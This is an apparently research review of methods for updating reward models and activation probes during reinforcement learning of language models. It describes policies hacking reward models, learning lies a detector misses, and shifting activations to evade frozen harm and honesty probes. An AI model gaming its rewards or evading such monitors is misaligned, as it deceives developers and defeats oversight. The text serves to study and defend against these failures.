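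If the parameters of two versions of a model differ by one unit, the data they produce differ by at most ε, so the slopes of their losses differ by at most εL. Because each slope rises by at least μ per unit, the two refitted models can differ by at most εL/μ. If this ratio is below 1 (ε < μ/L), refitting always brings the two versions closer together, and repeated retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point. Removing 99% of the distance to that model takes at most seven rounds with a ratio of 0.5 and 44 with a ratio of 0.9.

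For example, the condition fails for a reward model with one parameter, θ, which is the number of points it adds for an extra paragraph. Suppose that on the answers of a policy trained with θ, the best value for the parameter is 3 − 2θ. When θ is 0, the policy writes very short answers, and people would value another paragraph at 3 points. When θ is 3, the policy pads its answers so heavily that another paragraph would be worth −3. With the loss ½(θ − target)², both μ and L are 1, so the sensitivity has to be below 1, but it is 2.

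Full retraining replaces θ with 3 − 2θ each round. A slower update moves only a fraction η of the way:

θ ← θ + η(3 − 2θ − θ)

The stable value is 1, because 3 − 2 × 1 = 1. Subtracting 1 from both sides shows that each round multiplies the distance from 1 by 1 − 3η.

| η | θ after rounds 1 to 4, starting from 0 | Distance from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (full retraining) | 3, −3, 9, −15 | doubles each round |
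| 2/3 | 2, 0, 2, 0 | stays the same |
| 1/2 | 1.5, 0.75, 1.125, 0.94 | halves each round |
| 1/3 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | gone after one round |
| 0.1 | 0.3, 0.51, 0.66, 0.76 | falls by 30% each round |

Every refit in the top row fits its data perfectly but moves the reward model further from a usable value. The example has no noise, so more labels wouldn't help. A step size that is too large only adds noise to a running average of independent data, but it can make the whole loop diverge when the policy reacts to the reward model. Slower updating is therefore the stable choice even when fresh data are plentiful.

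Keeping old comparisons also slows the updates. If each round contributes equally and the reward model fits the average of all the targets so far, θ goes 3, 0, 1 and then stays at 1. The newest batch makes up all of the data in round one, half in round two and a third in round three, so the effective step size shrinks each round. This may partly explain why keeping all the comparisons worked best for Wolf and colleagues, although their explanation, that more data reduces overoptimisation, is simpler. But by round 20 a new batch makes up only 5% of the data, so the reward model will respond slowly if the policy changes for some other reason.

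Slower updating works here because the policy's response to a change in θ moves the best value in the opposite direction. If the best value were 3 + 2θ, each increase in θ would raise the best value by twice as much, and θ would grow without limit at any positive step size. The bank in *Performative Prediction* also faces a response that reinforces its changes, since charging risky borrowers more interest makes them more likely to default. The paper's general guarantee for small gradient steps depends on ε, which measures the size of a response but not its direction, so its condition is just as strict when the response opposes the change. With μ = L = 1, the guarantee requires ε below ½, so it doesn't cover the original example, even though the arithmetic shows that the smaller steps converge.

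### A stable reward model can still be a bad one

Stability means only that another refit would change nothing. Suppose a policy has collapsed into writing only 60-word summaries. Every new comparison is between two summaries of the same length, so the data provide no evidence that people would prefer 40 words, and no basis for changing how the reward model scores length. A developer who keeps training the same policy could repeat the loop indefinitely without improving the policy. Restarting from the original policy would bring shorter summaries back into the data.

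A stable model may not be the best available, even when judged only by its own errors. *Performative Prediction* illustrates this with a coin whose chance of heads depends on the forecast. If that chance is 70% plus a quarter of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%, retraining settles at a forecast of about 77%. This forecast matches the true chance of heads and has an average squared error of 0.179. A forecast of 90% would be too high, because the coin would then land heads 80% of the time, but its average squared error would be only 0.170, because the higher forecast makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict.

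The paper proves that the stable model and the lowest-error model are close when the sensitivity is small. For reward models, the lowest error may not be a sensible aim, since a reward model could achieve it by steering the policy toward answers that are easy to rank. Neither stability nor low error measures whether people like the answers, so a developer still has to ask people.

### Which conditions language models break

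A large reward model's loss is not strongly convex, and this matters more here than in ordinary training. *Performative Prediction* gives an example with a loss that is linear in θ, where θ ranges from −1 to 1. Because the loss has no curvature, the best fit is always at one end of the range. Even the smallest shift in the data when θ changes is enough to move the best fit to the opposite end, so retraining alternates between 1 and −1 forever.

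Wolf and colleagues point out that a small change in the reward model can greatly change the policy that reinforcement learning finds, so the limit on sensitivity generally fails. The size of the effect depends on the weight of the KL penalty, λ. Suppose two answers are equally likely under the starting policy and have the same score, and then one score rises by 0.01. If training reaches its optimum with λ = 0.05, the favoured answer's share rises from 50% to 55%. With λ = 0.0001, the value Wolf and colleagues used, it rises to practically 100%. Real training stops short of the optimum, so the policy changes less than this, but how much less is hard to calculate in advance.

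If the condition isn't met, a developer can't assume that the reward model will settle with more rounds, and has to check whether successive refits are getting closer together. The loop won't necessarily diverge, though. Wolf and colleagues' restarted policies improved over four rounds without meeting the condition.

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the theory to reinforcement learning in which deploying a policy changes both the rewards and how the environment responds to actions. Repeated retraining converges if the objective includes a strong enough penalty on the square of how often each state and action occur together. The penalty adds curvature that the original objective lacks, so it must be larger when the environment is more sensitive to the policy. The resulting policy is only approximately stable for the original objective.

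That proof treats every state separately, and the number of rounds it requires depends on the number of states, so it is impractical for language, where each possible text is a different state. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanović, 2024) replaces the list of states with a set of features on which rewards and transitions depend linearly. It also proves convergence from a finite sample of the policy's behaviour, provided the sample covers the relevant possibilities well enough. A sample from an overoptimised policy with little variety probably won't, and a language model's rewards are unlikely to be linear in any features known beforehand. The results support using a stronger penalty when successive refits swing back and forth, but they don't show how strong it should be.

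*Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) relaxes the condition in a different way, by assuming that only part of the data depends on the model. If a fixed share f doesn't, the ratio that has to stay below 1 becomes (1 − f)εL/μ. In the paragraph example, a developer could get this effect by always drawing more than half of the comparisons from the original policy, for which the best value is 3. With f = 0.6, full retraining converges, but to θ = 1.67 instead of 1. The best value on the answers that the policy then writes would be −0.33, so the reward model would have stopped changing while still rewarding the policy for paragraphs that people would prefer not to have.

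## Updating the reward model at every training step

When a developer retrains the reward model in rounds, the policy can overoptimise against it between rounds. Updating the reward model at every training step removes that gap, but people can't compare answers as fast as the policy writes them. For labels, developers have instead tried answer-checking programs, simulated raters, other language models and even the reward model's own scores. The results depend heavily on which source they use.

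### Training both models on mathematics problems

A program can label answers to mathematics problems by comparing them with a known solution. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method designed around the mistakes such a program makes. The paper uses Math-Verify, which finds the final answer with hand-written rules and rejects many correct answers because it can't parse them. On a test set with 549 correct and 549 wrong answers, it accepted 345 of the correct ones and 15 of the wrong ones. So 96% of the answers it accepted were correct, but so were 28% of those it rejected.

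A learned reward model copes better with unusual formats. Hong and colleagues fitted one with 1.5 billion parameters that reads the question, the known solution and the policy's answer, and gives a score between 0 and 1. It judged 89.4% of the test answers correctly, against 79.9% for Math-Verify. But a policy can learn to fool a learned model, so Cooper uses the learned model to score the policy and Math-Verify to help keep the learned model accurate. Each training step goes as follows:

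1. The policy writes 16 answers to each question in the batch.
2. The reward model scores them, and an update makes the policy more likely to write answers that scored above the average for their question.
3. Math-Verify checks the same answers, and one that it accepts, chosen at random, becomes the positive example.
4. An assistant language model rewrites that answer so that it reaches a wrong result. If Math-Verify accepts the rewrite, the assistant tries again. The first rewrite that Math-Verify rejects becomes the negative example.
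5. A second update makes the reward model score the positive example further above the negative one, using the usual loss for preference pairs.

The positive examples are trustworthy because Math-Verify rarely accepts a wrong answer. Its rejections are much less reliable, so Cooper creates negative examples by rewriting correct answers to make them wrong, rather than using rejected answers. This solves most of the problem. If one rewrite in 20 stayed correct by accident and Math-Verify made errors at the rates above, only about 2% of the negative examples would be correct answers.

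Each step updates the policy before the reward model, so the policy always trains against a reward model that hasn't yet learned from the current batch. This probably matters little, since one step changes the policy only slightly.

Hong and colleagues trained two small policies on 10,000 questions and tested them on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. With a frozen reward model, the Qwen policy's accuracy fell from 58% to below 52% around step 120, while its training reward climbed to nearly the maximum of 1.0. When the reward model was updated jointly with the policy, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy reached 58.05%. The table gives final accuracy in per cent.

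| Source of reward | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.63 | 29.58 |
| Frozen reward model | 29.70 | 20.70 |
| Math-Verify alone | 57.55 | 34.20 |
| Reward model updated at every step | 58.05 | 34.88 |

These results are strong evidence that the updates prevented a collapse. But joint training beat Math-Verify alone by less than a point, so there is much weaker evidence that a developer with a checking program also needs a reward model. A version of Cooper that rounded every score to 0 or 1 reached 57.15% with Qwen, slightly below Math-Verify alone.

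Hong and colleagues also tracked the reward model's accuracy on their test set of answers. It stayed near 89.7% throughout training, so the updates did not make the model less accurate on familiar kinds of answer. This result can't show that the reward model stayed accurate as the policy's answers changed, because a frozen reward model's accuracy on a fixed test also stays constant, however badly it misjudges the policy's new answers.

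Cooper also never trains the reward model on the policy's own wrong answers. Suppose the policy learns that the reward model gives higher scores to answers ending in "this has been verified". As long as some of those answers are correct, Cooper will pair one with a copy altered to be wrong. The copy may well keep the phrase, so the reward model can learn that the phrase doesn't matter. But if every answer to a question is wrong, Cooper has no positive example and skips the question. It therefore couldn't correct a policy that had already stopped solving problems, so the updates have to start before the policy relies entirely on an exploit.

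### How fresh data can ruin a reward model

Frequent updates can also do harm. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, trained a reward model to predict, from any unfinished solution, whether the final answer will be correct. That depends on which policy finishes the solution, because a weak policy might fail from a point where a stronger one would succeed. The reward model's predictions can therefore become outdated as the policy changes, even on text it has already seen. At each training step, they updated the reward model on the policy's latest correct and incorrect solutions, using labels from a checking program.

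In an ablation with Llama 3.2 1B, plain updates of this kind quickly drove the reward model's accuracy towards chance. The policy ended up worse than one trained with a frozen reward model, even though it also received reward directly from the checking program. The labels were fresh and mostly reliable, so stale or incorrect labels cannot explain the failure.

Gao, Chen and colleagues blame label imbalance. The checker accepted under 8% of their policy's solutions to training problems. Suppose the policy writes four solutions to a question and one is correct. A reward model that gives all four the same score s has an average loss of 0.69 at s = 0 and 0.56 at s = −1.10. It can therefore cut its loss by almost a fifth by learning that the policy usually fails on this question, without learning which solution is correct.

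That shortcut is probably worse here than in an ordinary reward model. A solution's score depends on how much more probable it is under one language model than under another. Since probabilities sum to one, the reward model can't lower the score of everything the policy usually writes without raising the score of things it rarely writes. The policy would then earn reward for strange text. On easy questions, where most solutions are correct, the shortcut would reward whatever the policy already does.

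The remedy has two parts, both based on μ, the share of the policy's solutions to a question that are correct. The first gives each correct solution a weight of 1 − μ and each wrong one a weight of μ. In the example, the correct solution gets a weight of 0.75 and the three wrong ones get 0.25 each, so the correct and wrong solutions have equal total weight and the best shared score is 0 again. The second adds ln(μ/(1 − μ)) to every score before computing the loss. In the example, this term is −1.10, which accounts for the question's difficulty, so the best shared score is again 0. Either way, the reward model can reduce its loss only by distinguishing correct solutions from wrong ones.

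Each part on its own prevented the collapse, and the two together worked best. The calculation above doesn't explain why the combination worked best, because in that calculation the two parts together overcorrect and make +1.10 the best shared score. It also leaves out a margin that the real loss requires between correct and wrong solutions.

Imbalance did less damage with Qwen3 0.6B, where a policy trained with unbalanced updates averaged 15.4% on five mathematics tests, compared with 16.7% with balancing. Step size may also have contributed to the Llama collapse, since the learning rate for the online updates was 200 times the rate for the initial fit. The two rates may not be comparable, because the reinforcement-learning stage trained small add-on matrices instead of all the weights. Smaller steps can also steady repeated retraining, but the ablation didn't test whether they would have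 helped here.

Cooper avoids the problem without special weights. Each of its updates compares one correct answer with one wrong one, so changing both scores by the same amount does not reduce the loss.

### New preferences after every batch

No program can check whether advice is good, so the labels for open-ended tasks have to come from someone's judgement. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, reduced the number of judgements needed. They used a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters as the policy. To simulate human raters, they used a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and fitted to real human preferences. After every batch of 64 prompts, they updated the policy's own reward model on the simulated raters' choices and then updated the policy. This reverses Cooper's order, so the policy trains against a reward model already updated on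 the current batch.

The method also tries to pick the most informative pair of answers for a rater to compare. For each prompt, the policy writes 16 answers, and 100 small networks attached to the reward model each predict which answer in any pair a rater would prefer. The rater then sees the pair on which those predictions vary most. When a prompt asked whether a comment was positive or negative, the most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral", where the rater's choice would show which label was better. The least informative was "Positive" and "Positive sentiment", which mean the same thing.

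With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method matched a policy trained with a reward model fitted once, to 200,000 labels on the starting policy's answers. Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold reduction in labels needed at the scale of a million labels, but they get that figure by extending two fitted curves well beyond the data. The same simulated rater both supplied the labels and judged the final policies, so the win rate doesn't reflect any difference between that rater and real people.

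Fresh labels alone didn't keep training stable. Earlier versions of the method received new choices with every batch, but still improved for a while and then got sharply worse. Stopping early or lowering the learning rate limited the damage but gave a weaker policy. A small change to the policy's update solved the problem. For each pair, the original rule changes an answer's probability in proportion to p − ½, where p is the reward model's estimate that a rater would choose it. If p is 0.6 for one answer, that answer gets a push of +0.1 and the other gets −0.1. The new rule adds a small positive constant to both. With an illustrative constant of 0.02, the pushes become +0.12 and −0.08.

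Asghari and colleagues call this an "affirmative nudge" and show that it prevents the late collapse, but they don't explain why. One possible explanation is that lowering an answer's probability doesn't determine which other text becomes more likely. After thousands of such updates, much of the probability could end up on text that nobody has compared. The nudge favours answers the policy has produced, which the reward model has at least had a chance to learn about. If this explanation is right, the collapse came partly from how the reward model's scores were used to update the policy, and a more accurate reward model might not have prevented it.

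### Updates without new labels

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, tried to keep a reward model current without collecting any labels. An ordinary reward model scores an answer from its text alone. Theirs, called R2M, also uses the policy's hidden states, which are the activations of the policy's last layer as it processes the answer, so the reward model's input changes as the policy changes. During training they update only the final scoring layer and a small attention layer that combines the hidden states with the reward model's own representation of the text. The large language model inside the reward model stays frozen, so each update takes little compute.

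R2M still trains on preference pairs, which it makes from its own scores. For each prompt, it treats the highest-scoring answer as preferred to the lowest-scoring one. A second term in the loss widens the gaps between scores.

A small calculation shows the risk. Suppose the reward model scores an exploit 0.2 points above a good answer, and these are the two answers that form the pair. Let d be the exploit's lead. With the usual preference loss and a step size η applied directly to the lead, an update on the reward model's own label is

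d ← d + η/(1 + e^d)

Self-labelling makes the reward model more confident in whatever ranking it started with. With η = 1, the lead grows from 0.2 to 0.65, 0.99 and 1.26 over three updates. If a person had labelled the pair correctly, the update would be d ← d − η/(1 + e^(−d)), and the lead would fall to −0.35, −0.76 and −1.08.

Even so, R2M outperformed a frozen reward model in the experiments. With Llama 3 8B as the policy, it raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a language model compares chat answers, from 30.2% to 38.2%. The hidden states were clearly useful, because replacing them with random noise cut the win rate to 26.4%. The reward model's accuracy on separate preference pairs also rose, from 72.3% to 78.6%. A reward model is more likely to rank its top and bottom answers correctly than two close ones, so training on the extremes can improve its accuracy on other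 answers, provided that most of its rankings are already right.

Huang and colleagues also tried updating only the scoring layer of an ordinary reward model on its own labels, without hidden states. This raised the win rate slightly for chat, to 31.8%, but lowered it for summaries from 75.3% to 66.9%. The policies trained against frozen reward models ended well above their starting point, so these experiments show that R2M can improve a run that was already going reasonably well. They offer little evidence about what it would do once a policy had found a serious exploit.

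### Penalties for newly found exploits

A developer can also correct the reward model's scores without changing the model itself. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for this called Dynalize. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 of the policy's recent answers and their scores, looking for undesirable patterns that the reward model seems to reward. It can then write one new penalty, such as a penalty for asking several questions at once. A smaller language model checks every answer against the active penalties and subtracts half a point for each match. Dynalize removes a penalty once no sampled answer triggers it.

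They tested this on clinical counselling and creative writing. When they trained on the reward model alone, the policy's habits became extreme. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%, and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The table shows each policy's score on an outside benchmark at its best point and after 200 steps.

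| Training | Counselling: best | Counselling: final | Writing: best | Writing: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The penalties raised the peak and cut the decline by more than half, but didn't eliminate it. Dynalize can only respond to habits that have already appeared in several answers, so the policy always has some time to benefit from a new one.

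Baldo and colleagues also tested whether they could fix the reward model itself. They used answers from the counselling run to build about 15,000 pairs, each matching a high-scoring answer that triggered no penalty with an answer that triggered at least one penalty. They added these to the original 30,000 or so training examples, refitted the reward model and trained a new policy against it. The benchmark score rose and then fell again while the reward kept climbing, and the new policy's exploits were mostly different from the old ones. Accuracy on the reward model's own test set barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%, and did not reveal the problem.

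This is good evidence that a list of known exploits doesn't make a reward model safe to optimise against. It doesn't show that continuous updating would fail, because they refitted the reward model only once, then froze it throughout the new run. The preferred answers also had to score in the top quarter under the old reward model, so the new one may have inherited some of its biases.

### Can the two models settle on a shared error?

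Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) object in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that evaluators and policies that adapt to each other often converge on shared blind spots instead of removing them. They argue that an evaluator reduces many qualities to one score, so very different answers can receive the same score. A valid proof and an invented one, for example, might both get full marks. If neither model's training ever distinguishes the two proofs, more updates won't help.

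Whether this happens depends on where the labels come from.

| Method | Source of labels or penalties | Errors that could survive |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Known solutions, through a checking program | Bad reasoning that reaches the right answer |
| Gao, Chen and colleagues | Known solutions, through a checking program | Bad reasoning that reaches the right answer |
| Asghari and colleagues | A simulated rater, standing in for people | Anything the rater consistently misjudges |
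| Huang and colleagues | The reward model's own scores | Any bad answer that the reward model ranks highest |
| Baldo and colleagues | A separate language model's opinion | Faults that this model overlooks or likes |

The objection is strongest against R2M, which has no external ground truth during training. The hidden states it uses show how the policy has changed, but not whether the change was good. Dynalize has an independent critic, but the critic is a language model and may well share another model's preferences.

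The two mathematics methods can check final answers against an outside standard, but they have no such standard for the reasoning. Gao, Chen and colleagues label every step of a solution by whether the final answer is correct, so a mistake that the policy later recovers from is labelled a success. They accept this noise because it gives them labels for every step without extra labelling work.

Even a fixed checking program can become less reliable as its inputs change. Math-Verify's 96% precision was measured on a test set in which half the answers were correct. If only one in ten of the policy's answers were correct, the same error rates would mean that 72% of the accepted answers were correct. More than a quarter of Cooper's positive examples would then be wrong answers, and the reward model would learn to prefer them and the policy to produce more like them. Harder questions therefore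 need a stricter checker, or a second check on the positive examples.

A shared error also goes undetected when the same evaluator is used for training and for measuring progress. In Dynalize's main counselling results, the language model that wrote the penalties also judged the benchmark, which could have biased the results in the method's favour. Baldo and colleagues repeated the evaluation with a different judge, Kimi K3. Averaged over the last quarter of training, the policy with penalties still led by 4.05 to 3.59, so a preference peculiar to one judge is unlikely to explain the lead. A preference common to most language models could still explain it, and only clinicians' ratings of the new replies could rule that out.

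## Training a model against probes that are frozen or refitted

Developers can also use an activation probe as a reward model, by training the policy to lower the probe's score for harm or dishonesty. Most reward models score only text, so the policy has to change what it writes to get a better score. A probe scores activations, so the policy can also get a better score by writing the same harmful answer but representing it differently internally. The developer would then have a harmful policy and a probe that no longer detects the harm.

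*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested whether updating the probe during training prevents this.

### The loss and the three regimes

The researchers fitted a linear probe to the activations at one layer. For each token of an answer, with activations h, the probe computes

z = w · h + b

where w is a list of weights and b is a constant. A positive z means that the probe classifies the token as harmful. The policy is then trained to minimise

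L = average of max(0, 1 + z) over the tokens of its answers + λ × KL

The first term is a hinge penalty. A token with z = 2 adds 3 to the loss, one with z = −0.5 adds 0.5, and one at −1 or below adds nothing, so training stops pushing a token once it is safely past the boundary. The KL penalty is computed only on a fixed set of harmless exchanges and averages over the original model's probabilities. It helps preserve the model's general abilities without keeping it close to its old answers to harmful requests.

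The researchers also tried 16 probes at once that read non-linear features of the activations. A token counts as harmful if any of the 16 scores is positive, and the loss adds up all 16 penalties.

For harmfulness, they trained Mistral 7B Instruct and a copy of Llama 3 8B Instruct whose refusals they had removed, both of which comply with most harmful requests. They fitted the probes to 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers from BeaverTails, a public dataset of labelled answers. For honesty, they trained the reasoning model Qwen3-14B and fitted probes at 16 layers to examples of honest answers and of lies told on instruction.

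At each training step, the policy answered 16 prompts, and the gradient of the loss passed through the probe into the policy. The harmfulness runs lasted up to 50 steps and the honesty runs up to 30. After each step, the researchers did one of three things with the probe:

- *Frozen*: they left it unchanged.
- *Continuously updated*: they trained it further from its current weights.
- *Refitted from scratch*: they discarded its weights and fitted a new probe.

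Both kinds of update reused the original answers and labels, but recomputed the activations by running the current policy on those answers.

### How the policy escaped a frozen probe

With frozen probes, the hinge penalty fell to zero but the policies stayed harmful. Their StrongREJECT score on 100 harmful requests stayed above 0.40 in every frozen run, on a scale from 0 (a harmless answer) to 1 (a fully useful harmful one).

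Updating the probe made a large difference. The table gives each run's score on 40 other harmful requests, measured at the least harmful checkpoint that kept at least 95% of the original model's performance on general tests.

| Model and probe | Before training | Frozen | Continuously updated | Refitted from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, one linear probe | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
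| Mistral, 16 non-linear probes | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Llama, one linear probe | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Llama, 16 non-linear probes | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.22 |

Neither kind of update was consistently better than the other. When the researchers evaluated the same checkpoints on these requests a second time, the scores differed by up to 0.16, so we can't tell from the table which update is preferable. Both beat the frozen probe by more than 0.16 in every row.

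In the frozen runs, the activations of harmful and harmless answers moved together in the direction that lowers the probe's score, z, until the harmful ones crossed the probe's boundary. The two groups stayed separable throughout. For example, if harmful answers start with a score of 2 and harmless ones with −2, and the policy shifts all its activations so that every score falls by 3, the harmful answers end at −1 and the harmless ones at −5.

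| | Harmful answers | Harmless answers | Penalty on harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | 2 | −2 | 3 |
| After the shift, frozen probe | −1 | −5 | 0 |
| After the shift, refitted probe | 2 | −2 | 3 |

The gap between the groups is 4 in every row. A constant shift needn't change what the policy writes, because later layers can compensate for it, so it needn't raise the KL penalty, which compares only output probabilities. Against a frozen probe, the shift removes the whole probe penalty. Refitting the probe moves its boundary to follow the activations, so the shift lowers the penalty only until the next refit. The policy can still lower the probe penalty by writing answers whose activations resemble those of harmless text, which is what the developer wants.

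If the developer had used the frozen probe only as a monitor, resetting its threshold would have restored most of its accuracy. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, suspect the same pattern in a smaller experiment, where training lowered a frozen probe's scores but mostly preserved their order. They fine-tuned a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters on toxic comments while penalising it for the probe's toxicity score. The probe's AUROC was still 0.94 afterwards, against 0.97 for newly fitted probes. The penalty did little to reduce toxicity, as 35% of the model's answers were toxic, compared with 38% when they fine-tuned without it.

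Raising b by 3 is enough to undo a shift like the one in the example. None of the three regimes updates b alone, so it's unclear whether doing so would have been enough in training. The updated probes' w also changed, rotating by up to about 90 degrees from its starting direction. The researchers attribute this rotation to changes in how the policy represents harm.

Some of that rotation may come from refitting the probe rather than from changes in the policy. Wehner and Fritz fitted ten probes to one unchanged model, each on a different sample of 500 examples, and found an average cosine similarity of 0.25 between their weights, which corresponds to an angle of about 76 degrees. Many directions can separate the two classes about equally well, so a probe can rotate a long way without the policy having changed much. Reusing the same examples at every refit should reduce this effect, and repeated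 refits on an unchanged model would show how much of it remains.

### Less harm, but few refusals

At the selected checkpoints, the policies trained against updated probes explicitly refused in at most 1% of their responses to harmful requests. Instead, they often answered a harmless version of the question or produced something that looked like compliance but had no usable content. When asked for a bomb-making tutorial, the Llama model gave a recipe for chicken fajitas and called it a "bomb dish". A large share of the responses, especially from Mistral, were broken text such as endlessly repeated phrases.

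This happens because the hinge penalty is zero anywhere on the safe side of the boundary, so it trains the policy to avoid certain activations but not to give good answers. StrongREJECT has the same limitation because it measures harmfulness, and repeated phrases are as harmless as a polite refusal. A score of 0.01 therefore doesn't mean that the policy handles harmful requests well. The damage was mostly limited to those requests, since the selected policies kept at least 95% of their general performance and refused no more than 6% of safe prompts.

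Honesty training had fewer side effects. The researchers used 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise says it believes. The honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe per layer, 0.70 with sets of non-linear probes and 0.75 with sets of linear ones. The answers stayed coherent, and the model improved by challenging false premises and admitting facts that it had concealed before training.

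These honesty scores are probably a little too high, because the researchers chose the checkpoint with the best MASK score and reported its score on the same 100 prompts. All the scores come from continuously updated probes, so they don't show whether a frozen probe would have failed at this task.

The reduction in harm was easy to undo. The researchers took the Llama policy trained against 16 updated probes and fine-tuned it on 400 ordinary, harmless conversations, and its StrongREJECT score rose from 0.09 to 0.83. After the same fine-tuning, the original Llama model, with its usual safety training, scored 0.12. A developer who relies on this method would have to test the policy again after every update, even one unrelated to safety.

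### Can a new probe still read the policy?

To check whether training had made the policies harder to monitor, the researchers fitted new linear probes to the finished models and tested them on held-out examples. For harmfulness, the new probes reached an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for probes on the two original models. For dishonesty, they reached 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 for the original models.

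This is good evidence that the policies still represented both properties in a form a linear probe can read. Updating the probe changed how the policies behaved, but it doesn't explain why the properties stayed readable, because new probes worked just as well on policies trained against frozen probes. With a single linear probe, for example, the AUROC for Llama was 0.90 in all three regimes.

A small change in AUROC can also mean a larger change in the detection rate at the threshold the deployer uses. The detection rates below assume that the scores in each class are normally distributed with the same spread, and that the deployer sets the threshold for a 1% false alarm rate.

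| AUROC | Share of bad examples detected |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 83% |
| 0.98 | 72% |
| 0.88 | 25% |
| 0.85 | 19% |

On this assumption, a fall from 0.99 to 0.98 lowers detection by 11 percentage points. The harmfulness probes would miss most harmful answers at such a strict threshold, but that was already true before training.

The high scores for dishonesty also depend on the test data. On MASK, new probes reached only 0.69 to 0.72, and a probe on the original model reached 0.73, so probes could barely detect dishonesty on these prompts even before training. The policy became more honest on them, but a developer couldn't rely on such a probe to check the improvement.

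### What refitting on old labels leaves untested

Refitting a probe on the original examples takes little work because the labels stay valid. A harmful text is still harmful when a different version of the policy processes it, so the developer only has to recompute the activations before refitting. The refitted probe then accounts for changes in how the policy represents the old texts, and in the experiment this was enough to stop the simplest way of evading the probe.

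Refitting a probe on stored examples provides no information about new kinds of text. If the policy starts producing endless lists of numbers, and no stored example resembles them, the probe's score for them is a guess, even after refitting with newer activations. Reweighting old comparisons for a reward model has the same limitation. A fourth regime, in which people label the policy's latest answers before each refit, would show whether new labels reduce the broken text. They probably would if the labellers marked broken answers as bad, though the probe would then be measuring quality as well as harm.

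The tests of the new probes have a similar gap. The tests closest to training used stored answers and answers written by the original model. They show that the trained policy represents other models' harmful text differently from harmless text, but not that a probe would catch the harmful answers the trained policy still writes itself, which are the ones the probe is most likely to have missed during training. To find out, the researchers would have to label enough of these answers, which is difficult once they are rare.

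### When a frozen detector was good enough

Training against a frozen detector doesn't always lead to evasion. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) used one to label training data. The detector read the original model's activations, so the policy couldn't evade it by shifting its own. It could evade the detector only by finding lies whose wording the detector missed.

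They simulated labellers who prefer a convincing lie to the truth unless the detector catches it. An undetected lie earned a reward of 2, the truth earned 1, and a detected lie earned −1. If the detector catches a share p of lies, a policy that lies indiscriminately can expect

2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p

Lying then has a higher expected reward than telling the truth only if p is below one third. At p = 0.7, a random lie has an expected reward of −0.1. Yet policies trained by reinforcement learning gave deceptive answers over 85% of the time when p was below roughly 0.7 to 0.75. The detector caught most of the lies in the dataset, but the policies had learned to produce lies that it missed.

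The outcome depended heavily on how much the policy could explore. DPO, which trains on a fixed set of answer pairs, kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates. Reinforcement learning also produced honest policies when the detector caught more than about 90% of lies or the KL penalty was strong. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, weakening the penalty turned a mostly honest policy into a deceptive one.

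Some of the deceptive policies were still detectable. One policy lied in 93% of its answers, and nearly all of those lies scored below the training threshold, but many scored well above truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught these but caused more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave recommend an accurate detector, a strong KL penalty, limited exploration and a separate monitor that is not used in training.

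These results are compatible with the failure of the frozen probes. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, the gradient passed through the probe, so it gave the change in the policy's activations that would lower the penalty fastest. Cundy and Gleave's policies had to find ways to evade the detector by trying different answers, and few answers evaded a good detector. Cundy and Gleave never refitted their detector, so it's unclear whether refitting would have fixed the runs that went wrong. If the policy finds a new style of lie, refitting on the old examples probably wouldn't be enough.

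### Should developers train on interpretability signals at all?

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued in 2025 that developers should not train models against probes, calling this "the most forbidden technique". The main concern is that a policy may learn to evade its developers' auditing tools without behaving any better. A developer who has trained against a probe can no longer treat a low score from that probe as independent evidence of safety.

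*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique*, a forum post, compares training against a probe to natural selection. Training produces bad behaviours, the probe catches some of them, and training removes those. After many repetitions, the behaviours that remain are the ones the probe doesn't catch. Under the post's proposal, developers could train this way provided they run their safety evaluations on an earlier version of the model, from before this training. But those evaluations can't detect problems that appear later, and the two versions may behave very differently. In the harmfulness experiments, the earlier version was more harmful.

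The researcher Neel Nanda argued in 2026 for studying training against probes further. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* agrees that both the benefits and the risks to interpretability tools need more experiments, and presents its results as evidence against a blanket ban on the practice.

These results are fairly strong evidence that training against a probe doesn't always destroy the information that later probes need, but weaker evidence that frequent refitting is safe. A policy trained against a frozen probe can lower the penalty by shifting its representations in a way that leaves new probes working. Refitting can make that shift ineffective, but the policy could still lower the penalty by making harmful and harmless text hard for any linear probe to separate. Fifty steps may be too few for this to happen. When the researchers refitted the probe from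 scratch, some later layers became harder to read, although other layers remained readable. Their audits used only linear probes, so other interpretability tools might have given different results.

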